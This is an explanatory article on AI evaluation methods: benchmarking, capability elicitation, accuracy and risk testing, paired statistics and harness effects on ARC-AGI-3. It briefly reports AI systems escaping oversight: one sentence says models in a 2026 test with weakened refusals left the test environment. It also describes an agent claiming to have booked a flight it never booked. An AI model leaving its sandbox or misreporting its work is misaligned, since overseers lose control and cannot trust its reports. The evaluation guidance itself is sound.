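# What AI evaluations can and cannot show: benchmarking, capability discovery, functional accuracy testing and risk testing

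## The four questions an AI evaluation can answer

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of a product that contains one. Evaluators give it a set of inputs, judge each response by a rule they chose beforehand, and combine the judgements into a result, usually a percentage. Developers evaluate their models while building them and again before release. Buyers evaluate products before signing a contract, and regulators increasingly want to see the results. Companies and governments base some high-stakes decisions about releasing models partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science of AI risk.

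People evaluate AI for different reasons. A buyer may want to know which of several models does better on the same test (benchmarking). A researcher may want to know the most a model can do under favourable conditions (capability discovery). A hospital or bank wants to know whether the product it is about to install does its job correctly (functional accuracy testing), and a safety team wants to know what harm the product could cause (risk testing). A result can be strong evidence on one of these questions but weak evidence or none on another.

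### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has test cases, a protocol, a grader, a metric and something under test. A test case, or item, is one input together with whatever the grader needs to judge the response. In an exam, that is a question and its correct answer. For an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools over many steps, it may be a simulated airline with seats, customers and a database. The protocol specifies which items to use, how to word the instructions, how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use.

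The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may say at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the agent's statement will pass the agent even if it made no reservation.

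A metric is a formula that turns many judgements into one figure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the metric from the criterion, which is the quality the evaluators care about, and warns that people who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice. For example, a program might score a medical letter by counting the words it shares with a letter a doctor wrote. The evaluators want the letter to be correct, but the program measures only resemblance, so changing one digit in a dose barely affects the score.

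The same raw results can also lead to opposite verdicts, depending on the metric. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of its independent attempts at a task. The chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Anthropic recommends the first measure for agents whose users need consistency and the second for tools where one good answer is enough.

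### Model and system

An AI evaluation can test either a model, which is the trained network, or a system, which is the product built around the model, including its instructions, data, tools and filters. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), describes how a common fault, inventing false information, can differ between the two. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy and, if it can take actions, process the wrong refund. Even a model that ranks high on a public leaderboard can still fail once a company combines it with its own data, filters and workflows.

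A model can perform very differently on its own than when people use it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases, some with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and some with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access to it, but the doctors with access scored only 2 points higher, a difference that chance could easily produce. A follow-up trial used the same cases and scoring, but had the doctor and model assess each case independently before the model wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. The doctors' accuracy was 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources.

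Both trials used written cases, so neither shows how patients would have fared. Still, the model's solo score was a very poor predictor of how much doctors gained from using it in the first trial. *Six misconceptions* recommends that evaluators test the configuration people will actually use and specify the prompts, settings, tools and workflow along with the score.

### Four tests of one assistant

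The four purposes are easier to tell apart when applied to a single product. The example here is a fictional hospital assistant that drafts discharge letters, and every number about it is invented. When a patient is ready to go home, the assistant reads the notes, laboratory results and medication chart, then drafts a letter to the patient's family doctor with the diagnosis, treatment, any medication changes and follow-up. A hospital doctor corrects the draft and signs it. The supplier built the assistant on a general-purpose model, adding instructions, read access to patient records, and a filter that stops any letter naming a drug absent from the chart.

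Before building anything, the supplier had to choose between two models. It benchmarked them by giving both the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions from medical examinations, with the same instructions and scoring. Model A answered 870 correctly and model B 830. The supplier learned that A does better than B on these questions, and it chose A.

The supplier then wanted to know whether model A could do the hardest part of the work at all, reconstructing a correct medication list from a long record with contradictory entries. Its engineers picked 40 difficult records, gave the model a drug database, refined the instructions using other records, and allowed ten attempts at each case. The model produced a fully correct list at least once for 34 of the 40. This is capability discovery, and refining the instructions is part of what evaluators call elicitation, drawing out a model's full ability.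 The six failures are weaker evidence about the model's ability than the 34 successes, because a better prompt might have produced correct lists for those records too.

The hospital wanted to know whether the letters were accurate, so it ran a functional accuracy test. It drew 500 discharges at random from the previous year and ran the complete assistant on them with the settings the wards would use. The test used one draft per discharge, rather than the best of ten attempts, because a busy doctor will ask for only one. Two doctors compared every draft with the patient's record and found that 460 (92%) had no errors that would need correcting before signature.

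The hospital's safety officer began the risk test with a threat model, which describes the steps that lead to a harm and the person harmed. In this one, a ward changes a patient's dose of a blood thinner on the last day, the letter repeats the old dose, nobody notices, and the patient bleeds at home. Testers wrote 300 artificial records with late or conflicting dose changes. For 9 of them, the assistant put the old dose in the letter, so it can make the first mistake in this scenario. The 3% is not an estimate of how often this happens on the wards, where most records have no late or conflicting dose changes. The test also did not measure how often the signing doctor would catch the mistake.

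| Question | Kind of evaluation | Evidence it needs | What counts as success | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model does better on this test? | Benchmarking | The same items, conditions and scoring for every model | A lead over the other model that is too large for chance to explain | Model A does better than model B on these items, under these conditions |
| What is the most this model can do? | Capability discovery | Demanding tasks and a serious effort at elicitation | The model completes the task, even if only in some attempts | The model can do at least this much under favourable conditions |
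| Does this system do its job correctly? | Functional accuracy testing | Cases that represent real use, the whole system in its ordinary configuration, and a reliable standard of correctness | The share of correct results reaches a level that the user chose beforehand | The system is right about this often on work of this kind |
| What harm could it cause? | Risk testing | A threat model, and cases that follow or provoke its steps | Testers find a route to the harm and measure how often it works; the system passes if the rate stays under a limit chosen beforehand | The system can contribute to this harm in these ways, or these particular attempts did not bring it about |

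The same test cases can be used to answer different questions. Anthropic's engineers start with tasks that an agent mostly fails, to learn what it can do. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, the engineers keep running them after every product change to check that nothing has broken. A 60% pass rate would be encouraging at first, but at this later stage it would suggest that a change had broken something.

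### Other ways of dividing the field

The division into four questions is a working convenience. No standards body has adopted it, and there is no settled vocabulary to compare it with. *Outline* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plan for a future international standard, treats evaluation as the umbrella term and testing as one of several evaluation methods. It distinguishes verification, which establishes whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether it meets the needs of its intended use. The hospital's check of 500 letters would be validation in that scheme. NIST notes that people use some key terms inconsistently even within AI. In August 2026, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), it was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

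Other sources classify evaluations differently. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three motives: developers want to check that a change has broken nothing, users want to choose from a ranking, and scientists want to know where the field stands. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides safety evaluations into tests of a model's outputs and tests of what people can accomplish with the model. Risk testing includes both kinds. The distinction is useful because a model that can state a dangerous fact may add nothing to what a search engine already provides.

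Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) give the broadest classification of AI evaluations in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*. They annotated more than 125 papers by goals, methods and research culture, and found six clusters. Benchmarking (57% of the papers) compares systems. Many people call any evaluation an "eval", but Burden and colleagues use "evals" for safety work (10%). This often takes the form of red teaming, in which people or programs search for failures and adapt their attempts to what they find. Work rooted in software verification (8%) seeks guarantees that a system stays within stated bounds. Studies of real-world impact (3%), often randomised trials like the ones with the doctors, measure what changes when people use AI. The other two clusters aim at understanding systems. Construct-oriented work (12%) infers an underlying ability from patterns in the responses, and exploratory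 work (14%) tests hypotheses about how a system arrives at its answers. The percentages describe a sample chosen for variety, and Burden and colleagues concede that benchmarking may be overrepresented in it.

This map has no separate cluster for capability discovery. Best-case performance appears as one way of summarising results, and tests for dangerous capabilities fall under safety. That arrangement is partly reasonable, since fear of misuse motivates much of the effort to find a model's limits. But it groups findings about ability with findings about harm, which are different. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability assessments measure what a model can do, and that their results cannot express risk on their own.

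Burden and colleagues observe that this ambiguity also appears in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which uses "evaluation" in two senses. In Article 51(1), it means using suitable technical tools to measure whether a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Developers of models with such capabilities have extra duties, including one in Article 55(1) to perform "model evaluation" to identify and mitigate systemic risks. There the word means looking for danger. A high benchmark score might largely settle whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but it would do little to fulfil the duty about risk.

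The term "capability evaluation" is also ambiguous. Burden and colleagues note that developers and regulators use it when deciding whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies adopting AI use it when assessing whether a system can take over a particular task. Someone who sees the term in a report has to find out which meaning is intended.

### Purpose as the first decision

Evaluators have to state the purpose of an evaluation if the terms used don't make it clear. The first step in *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, is to determine why they are running the evaluation. They may want to compare the capabilities of several models, for example, or assess the risk that people will misuse a model for cyberattacks. The guide was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries,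 including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya.

Next they name the construct, the ability or concept they intend to measure. They should define it precisely, state what it leaves out, and measure any components separately. For the discharge assistant, the construct might be "the ability to write a correct discharge letter", with components such as finding the relevant facts in a record, knowing some medicine, and writing clearly.

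Evaluators then examine construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The guide directs them to explain why the tasks and the metric suit the definition, compare the test with similar ones, and discuss its limitations. The 1,000 examination questions are a poor test of letter writing because they touch on medical knowledge but don't involve the record or any writing. They may still be an excellent test of examination knowledge. The same test can therefore be valid for one claim and invalid for another. A related concept, external validity, concerns whether results from test conditions carry over to real ones.

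The purpose of an evaluation also affects how it is run. The network advises evaluators to score all models' outputs in the same way whatever the aim, but to be flexible about how the models produce them. An evaluator testing a model's capabilities may adapt the instructions to suit it, because they would learn little about its ability from a prompt that works badly for it. Evaluators can use average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk.

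The guide mostly covers automated tests of capability. It excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results, so evaluators have to work out for themselves what they can conclude from their scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft guide in January 2026, likewise puts objectives first and says that benchmark evaluations cannot meet all of them.

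### One score, two questions

In European practice, the same number can serve as both a benchmark score and evidence about systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Its glossary defines model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk and lists benchmarks among the methods. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool.

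Under the code, a developer can treat an earlier model as a "safe reference model" if, for example, that model has passed the full risk assessment and the developer knows enough about how it works. A new model may then count as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions. One is that its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than the reference model's.

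Suppose the old model answers 62% of a set of virology questions correctly and the new one 61% (these figures are also invented). As a benchmark result, the scores show that the new model does no better on those questions. Under the code, they also count towards a finding that the new model poses no greater biological risk. That finding has practical effects, such as exempting the developer from the usual requirement to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release.

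The scores support the finding only if the questions track the ability an attacker would need, the testers drew out both models' abilities equally well, and the new model is no more likely than the old one to help with a dangerous request. The scores alone don't establish any of this. Samwald and colleagues evidently recognized this, because the other two conditions address part of the gap. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and must know of no difference in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially. The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error. A developer who reported only the 61% and the 62% would have shown only how two models compare on a set of virology questions.

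## Benchmarking: comparing models on the same test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed scoring method. Because every model is given the same questions, evaluators can compare scores, which home-made tests don't allow. The supplier of the hospital assistant relied on such a comparison when it chose model A, which answered 870 of 1,000 examination questions correctly, over model B, which answered 830. Its choice was sound only if it ran both models under comparable conditions and the 40-question lead was not due to chance alone.

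### Running a benchmark

Evaluators usually start by surveying public benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to write down what each benchmark is said to measure, look for evidence that it does, and read some of its questions. A benchmark may measure the ability of interest directly or measure something related to it. The supplier's examination questions tested medical knowledge rather than letter writing, so the supplier also needed a reason to think that a model with more medical knowledge would write better letters.

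The benchmark's difficulty has to suit the models, because a test on which they all score near 0% or all score near 100% can't separate them. It also needs enough questions, and evaluators can use a power analysis to calculate beforehand how small a difference a given number of questions is likely to detect. The questions should be varied, since a set drawn from one textbook may reward familiarity with that textbook's style. A model's score may be too high if the questions were in its training data.

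The settings in a test's protocol, such as how much a model may reason before it answers and whether it can run code, can matter as much as the choice of model. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) compares developers' own figures for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% without tools and 100% when it could run code. GPT-5.2 therefore looks better when neither model uses tools, but the two look equal if Gemini's score with code is used instead.

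Internet access is an especially important setting because it may let a model look up the answers. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) describes NIST's warning about this in AI 800-2, its January 2026 draft guide to benchmark evaluations.

After the run, evaluators read some of the responses to look for bugs. For example, if a length limit cuts off a response before the answer appears, the program will probably mark it wrong, even though the full response might have been correct. Evaluators then score the responses and report the result with its uncertainty, as a standard error or confidence interval. According to Smith, NIST also wants evaluators to limit their claims to what the benchmark covers.

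### Identical scoring, and sometimes identical prompts

Scoring has to be identical because a difference between graders looks like a difference between models. Suppose the answer key to a chemistry question has "0.5 mol" and a model responds "half a mole". A program that compares text will reject this response, but a more lenient grader will accept it. If two models answer the same number of questions correctly, and 5% of each model's responses are correct but worded unexpectedly, a developer using the lenient grader will report a score 5 percentage points higher than a rival using the strict one.

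Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee fairness. A program that looks for a letter after the word "Answer" will penalise a model that habitually ends with a full sentence. An AI grader may give higher scores to a particular style. The network therefore tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample of responses. For a comparison, that sample should include responses from every model, since a grader's accuracy can differ from one model to another.

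Whether models should get identical prompts depends on what the comparison is meant to find out. If a company plans to replace the model in an existing product without rewriting the product's instructions, it should test both models with those exact instructions. The company wants to know which model works better with them, and a model that needs different wording is worse for this purpose.

Using the same prompt to compare two models' capabilities is unfair if the prompt was developed on one of them. Suppose engineers spend six months refining instructions for an old model, then give the same instructions to a new one. If the new model scores lower, it may be less capable, or the instructions may just need to be refined for it too. A better comparison puts the same effort into each model's prompt, such as ten revisions tested on practice questions that aren't in the benchmark. Evaluators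 should document each revision and its effect so that readers can check whether one model got more help. If the budget allows, they can report results for both a common prompt and adapted prompts.

Reasoning effort raises a similar problem. Many models can spend more or less computation on an answer, and using more usually raises both the score and the cost. Two models may therefore rank differently when compared at equal cost than when each runs at maximum effort. Both comparisons are valid, but a buyer with a fixed budget needs the one at equal cost.

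A single organisation can keep conditions the same by running all the tests. NIST began such a programme in July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them all on data it withholds from the developers, using the same metrics and scoring. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, and are for models that handle both images and text.

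### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A score of 90% can refer to either of two kinds of accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of a similar kind, of which the benchmark contains only some. Most people who consult a benchmark probably care about generalised accuracy, since they will be asking the model other questions.

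Evaluators usually estimate either quantity by the average score over the benchmark's n questions. The difference lies in the uncertainty. The usual formula for the standard error, which indicates how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the question scores. If each answer scores 1 or 0 and the model gets a proportion p right, s is very nearly √(p(1 − p)). For 90% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 86% to 94%.

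NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this formula gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. Two extreme cases show why. Suppose a model always answers the same 178 questions correctly and always fails the other 20. Running the benchmark again would give the same score, so there is no uncertainty about its benchmark accuracy. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain, because a different set of 198 questions might have contained 15 that it fails, or 25. If the model instead has a 90% chance of success on every question, the questions are interchangeable, and all the uncertainty comes from chance variation between runs.

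Real models fall between these extremes. If B is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, W is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and the evaluator runs each question k times, then

variance of the estimate of benchmark accuracy = W / (kn)

variance of the estimate of generalised accuracy = (B + W/k) / n

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Running each question more often reduces W/k but does not change B. In the second case, where B is zero, ten attempts per question would cut the standard error from 2.1 points to 0.7. In the first case, they would not reduce it at all, and the evaluator would need more questions.

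Keller and colleagues also recommend generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that is common in other fields but that few AI evaluators use. (The "models" here are statistical ones.) In its simplest form, such a regression estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 2.2 has a 90% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance for one of difficulty 2.2. The regression treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population, usually one with a bell-shaped distribution, which lets evaluators reach conclusions about questions outside the benchmark.

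Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed models gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions about the data. Evaluators can check some of these, but if the assumptions are badly wrong, the narrow intervals will be misleading.

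Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The evaluators could be confident that one model was better on the benchmark's questions, but not that it would be better on similar ones. A report can express either claim as "model A outperforms model B".

The difficulty estimates also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than the physics and biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. An evaluator who picks "hard" questions by those labels may therefore get a set that isn't especially hard for a model.

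Two tasks can have the same average score but differ in how the scores vary. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the fallacies, performance varied less between questions, and the models were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. In the formulas above, B is larger for the tables and W is larger for the fallacies, so repeated attempts would increase precision more for the fallacies.

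### A three-point lead on 198 questions

Suppose model A scores 90% (178 correct answers) and model B scores 87% (172) on a benchmark of 198 questions, the same number as in GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered each question once, and the evaluator wants to know which model is better at questions of this kind.

The simplest method treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples of questions. The standard error is 2.1 points for A and 2.4 for B, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.4²), or about 3.2 points. A's lead of 3 points is smaller than that. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from about −3 to +9 points, so the results are compatible with anything from B being slightly better to A being far better.

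But the models answered the same questions, and this method ignores that. A question that defeats A will often defeat B as well, and such questions contribute nothing to the difference between them. A paired analysis looks only at the questions on which the models disagreed. If A alone was right on b questions and B alone on c, the lead is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / √n

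A six-question lead means that b − c = 6, but the number of disagreements can vary widely. The table's last column gives the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if each disagreement were equally likely to favour A or B.

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the lead | Chance of a split this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 17 | 3.2 points | 43% |
| 13 | 7 | 2.2 points | 26% |
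| 8 | 2 | 1.6 points | 11% |
| 6 | 0 | 1.2 points | 3% |

The first row is roughly what we would expect if the two models' results were independent, and in that case the paired analysis is no more precise. Its precision increases as the models' failures overlap more. By the usual 5% standard, though, only the last row would count as good evidence that A is better, and there B got no question right that A got wrong. With seven wins for A and one for B, the chance is 7%, which is above the threshold.

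Readers need the results for each question to calculate these figures, which is a good reason for evaluators to publish them. With only the two percentages, readers have to use the unpaired method, which tends to be too cautious. By that method, a 3-point lead at this level would need almost 900 questions to reach the 5% standard. The hospital supplier had 1,000 questions and a 4-point lead, with a standard error of 1.6, so model A's advantage is unlikely to be luck.

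Leaderboards add another difficulty because readers use them to compare many models at once. Twenty-two models form 231 pairs. If all 22 were equally good, tests at the 5% standard would still find a "significant" difference in about a dozen pairs. The top model has probably also had some luck, so its score will tend to fall a little on new questions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, recommends comparing models statistically and analyzing their errors.

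### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines, shows how quickly a benchmark can approach saturation. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, in a paper of the same name, the best model scored 8%. By December 2025, the scores Buntz collected ranged from 25.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 41.0% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think.

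The best score had risen about fivefold in under a year, though tools may account for some of the rise. Buntz's table doesn't show whether the models used tools on this test. Measuring how much the models themselves improved requires comparing scores obtained under the same conditions, including the same access to tools.

At first, Humanity's Last Exam was almost too hard to rank models, because their scores were all close to zero. In December 2025, the leading models' scores spanned 16 points, so the test separated them well. It also left plenty of room for better models to score higher, although errors in the answer key may make the last few points unattainable.

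Scores on GPQA-Diamond were closer to the maximum by then. Buntz lists 87% for Claude Opus 4.5 and between 91.9% and 93.8% for two versions each of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A model at 93.8% misses about 12 of the 198 questions, and one at 91.9% misses about 16. If the scores are treated as unpaired, the 1.9-point difference has a standard error of 2.6 points. The ranking of those four models is therefore close to meaningless, although a buyer could reasonably conclude that all four are good at questions of this kind.

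Under the equation for ability and difficulty, equal gains in ability raise scores less as they approach 100%. On a question of difficulty 0, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 lifts its chance of answering correctly from 50% to 73%. Raising it by the same amount from 2.2 to 3.2 lifts the chance only from 90% to 96%. So a curve that flattens as it approaches 100% is poor evidence that progress has slowed. Evaluators who want to keep measuring progress need a harder benchmark, and they should run some of the same models on both benchmarks to connect the old scores with the new ones.

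### What benchmarks do well, and where they stop

Benchmarks keep the same questions and scoring, so an evaluator can track progress from last year's model to this year's, as long as the scores stay between the floor and the ceiling. They are also cheap enough for an organisation to screen a dozen models and keep three for closer study. The network considers automated evaluations particularly valuable as a baseline or screening tool, alongside periodic review by people.

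Comparing models on the same test is perhaps most useful for catching regressions, which are things that get worse when a developer changes a product. Suppose an update lowers a system's score on 1,000 questions from 870 to 850. An unpaired comparison, which treats the two scores as independent, gives the 2-point drop a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the drop could easily be noise. But the old and new versions will usually agree on most questions. If the update broke 30 answers and fixed 10, a paired comparison gives a standard error of 0.6 points, and the drop is more than three times as large. The paired comparison also gives engineers a list of 30 questions to investigate.

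Automation limits what a benchmark can cover. Smith reports that NIST, in its AI 800-2 draft, considers automated benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well where quality is a matter of opinion, where conditions keep changing, or where a person works with the model. For example, a benchmark can show whether a model picks the right diagnosis from four options, but it is much less suited to showing whether a family doctor will find a discharge letter clear, or whether the hospital doctor who signs it will notice a mistake. The network adds that a decision to automate can distort an evaluation by drawing evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily.

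The draft is apparently still not final. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, and the network was still citing the initial public draft in July. NIST said in January that it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation, and in November it invited comments on one of them with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (SI presumably stands for superintelligence.) Uplift is how much more people can accomplish with a model's help, so a benchmark that tests the model alone can't measure it.

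Some of the comments on AI 800-2 asked for evaluations to measure more than accuracy. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University used more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models to show that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only slightly. They defined a reliable agent as one that behaves the same way each time, performs consistently despite small changes in wording or conditions, and predicts when it is likely to fail.

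Two agents can both score 70% on ten tasks even if one completes the same seven every time and the other has a 70% chance of completing each task. A company could use the first agent for those seven tasks and give the other three to a person, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. A single run isn't enough to distinguish the two agents, so the Princeton researchers ran each task five times and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

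## Capability discovery: finding out what a model can do

An agent with a 70% chance of completing each of ten tasks can do all ten, but it will typically fail about three of them in a single run. That run shows only how the agent performed on one occasion. Capability discovery aims to find out what the agent can do, so evaluators vary the conditions that a benchmark holds fixed.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that an AI agent can fail a task on one run and succeed on another. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs each agent six times on each of a set of software tasks. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single run would have missed the agent's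 ability to do some of the mixed tasks. Even six failures don't prove that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 10% chance of success per run will fail all six runs 53% of the time, and evaluators would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Repetition won't help if something in the set-up makes success impossible, such as a length limit that cuts off every answer. Evaluators then have to change the set-up. Let E be every procedure they consider fair, meaning every combination of prompt, tools, number of attempts and further training that fits a given budget. Let p(e) be the model's success rate under procedure e. A benchmark estimates p for one procedure, while a discovery test tries to estimate

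ability = the highest p(e) for any procedure e in E

Evaluators cannot try every procedure, so the highest success rate they find is a lower bound on the model's true ability. That ability also depends on what E includes. For example, a model may be able to keep a company's accounts with a spreadsheet but not without one.

### What a discovery test varies

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A model may fail because the instructions are ambiguous or because it answers in a format that the grader rejects. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests clarifying the instructions, adjusting the format to suit the model, and trying different levels of reasoning effort. Evaluators can revise prompts by hand or have a language model do it.

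Tools and repeated attempts can add much more. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. A success among many attempts is good evidence of ability only if luck is very unlikely to produce one. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if they can tell which one is right. That is easy for a program that either runs or crashes, but much harder for a medication list.

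Evaluators can also change the model itself by briefly training it on examples of the task. This may teach it the expected format or stop it refusing, but it may also teach it something new. If the model then succeeds, that shows someone can give it the ability with that much training, not necessarily that it had the ability before. The network's definition of elicitation covers both unlocking a model's abilities and enhancing them. Someone worried about misuse may not care about the difference, because if a hundred examples and an afternoon of computing are enough, a criminal with a copy of the model could do the same.

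Evaluators may also have to deal with refusals, since a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. The network tells them to record whether the developer's safeguards were on or off, why they chose that setting, and how they got around any safeguards. Capability discovery can also be hazardous. In 2026, a capability test run with weakened refusals ended with models leaving the test environment.

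### Two settings that tripled a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number human players needed. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, used the same simple harness for every model. (A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves.)

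OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly under that harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It could still see its past moves and brief notes, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which condenses a long history into a summary. On the public games, the model then scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

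OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it already used both settings in its own products, so there is little reason to suspect that it tailored them to these games. ARC Prize later found a large effect too, with a newer model and on games outside the public set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, both with the standard harness and with one that keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

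| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An evaluator with only the standard harness could have tried all six levels of reasoning effort, seen the gains shrink at the higher levels, and concluded that the model was close to its limit at 62.7%. But changing the harness made more difference than raising the effort. With the other harness, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. That harness also reduced the cost of the run at maximum effort from about $26,000 to $17,000.

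The results in both columns are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the other to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It now plans to publish both, clearly labelled. ARC Prize also tried a third set-up in which Astra could run code. The model wrote software for each game, including a maze solver that it extended when guards and patrols appeared. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no such help.

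Comparing a score from one column with a score from the other can mislead. The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, though it noted that OpenAI had not used the official test environment. It also quoted François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, as saying that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue". He considers different settings acceptable if developers clearly report them and the cost.

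### Tuning without overfitting

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose engineers try 20 prompts on the same 40 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of success on every task whichever prompt they use. The scores will still vary by chance, and the best of the 20 will be about 65% on average. If the engineers report that figure, they overstate the model's success rate by 15 percentage points. This is overfitting, because they chose the prompt based on chance results on one set of tasks.

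The remedy is to choose the procedure on some tasks and measure the result on others. The network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, which evaluators use to experiment by hand and see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, on which they compare prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which they leave unseen until the tuning is over and then use for the reported score.

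According to the network, one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation is using the same data for tuning and for the final score.

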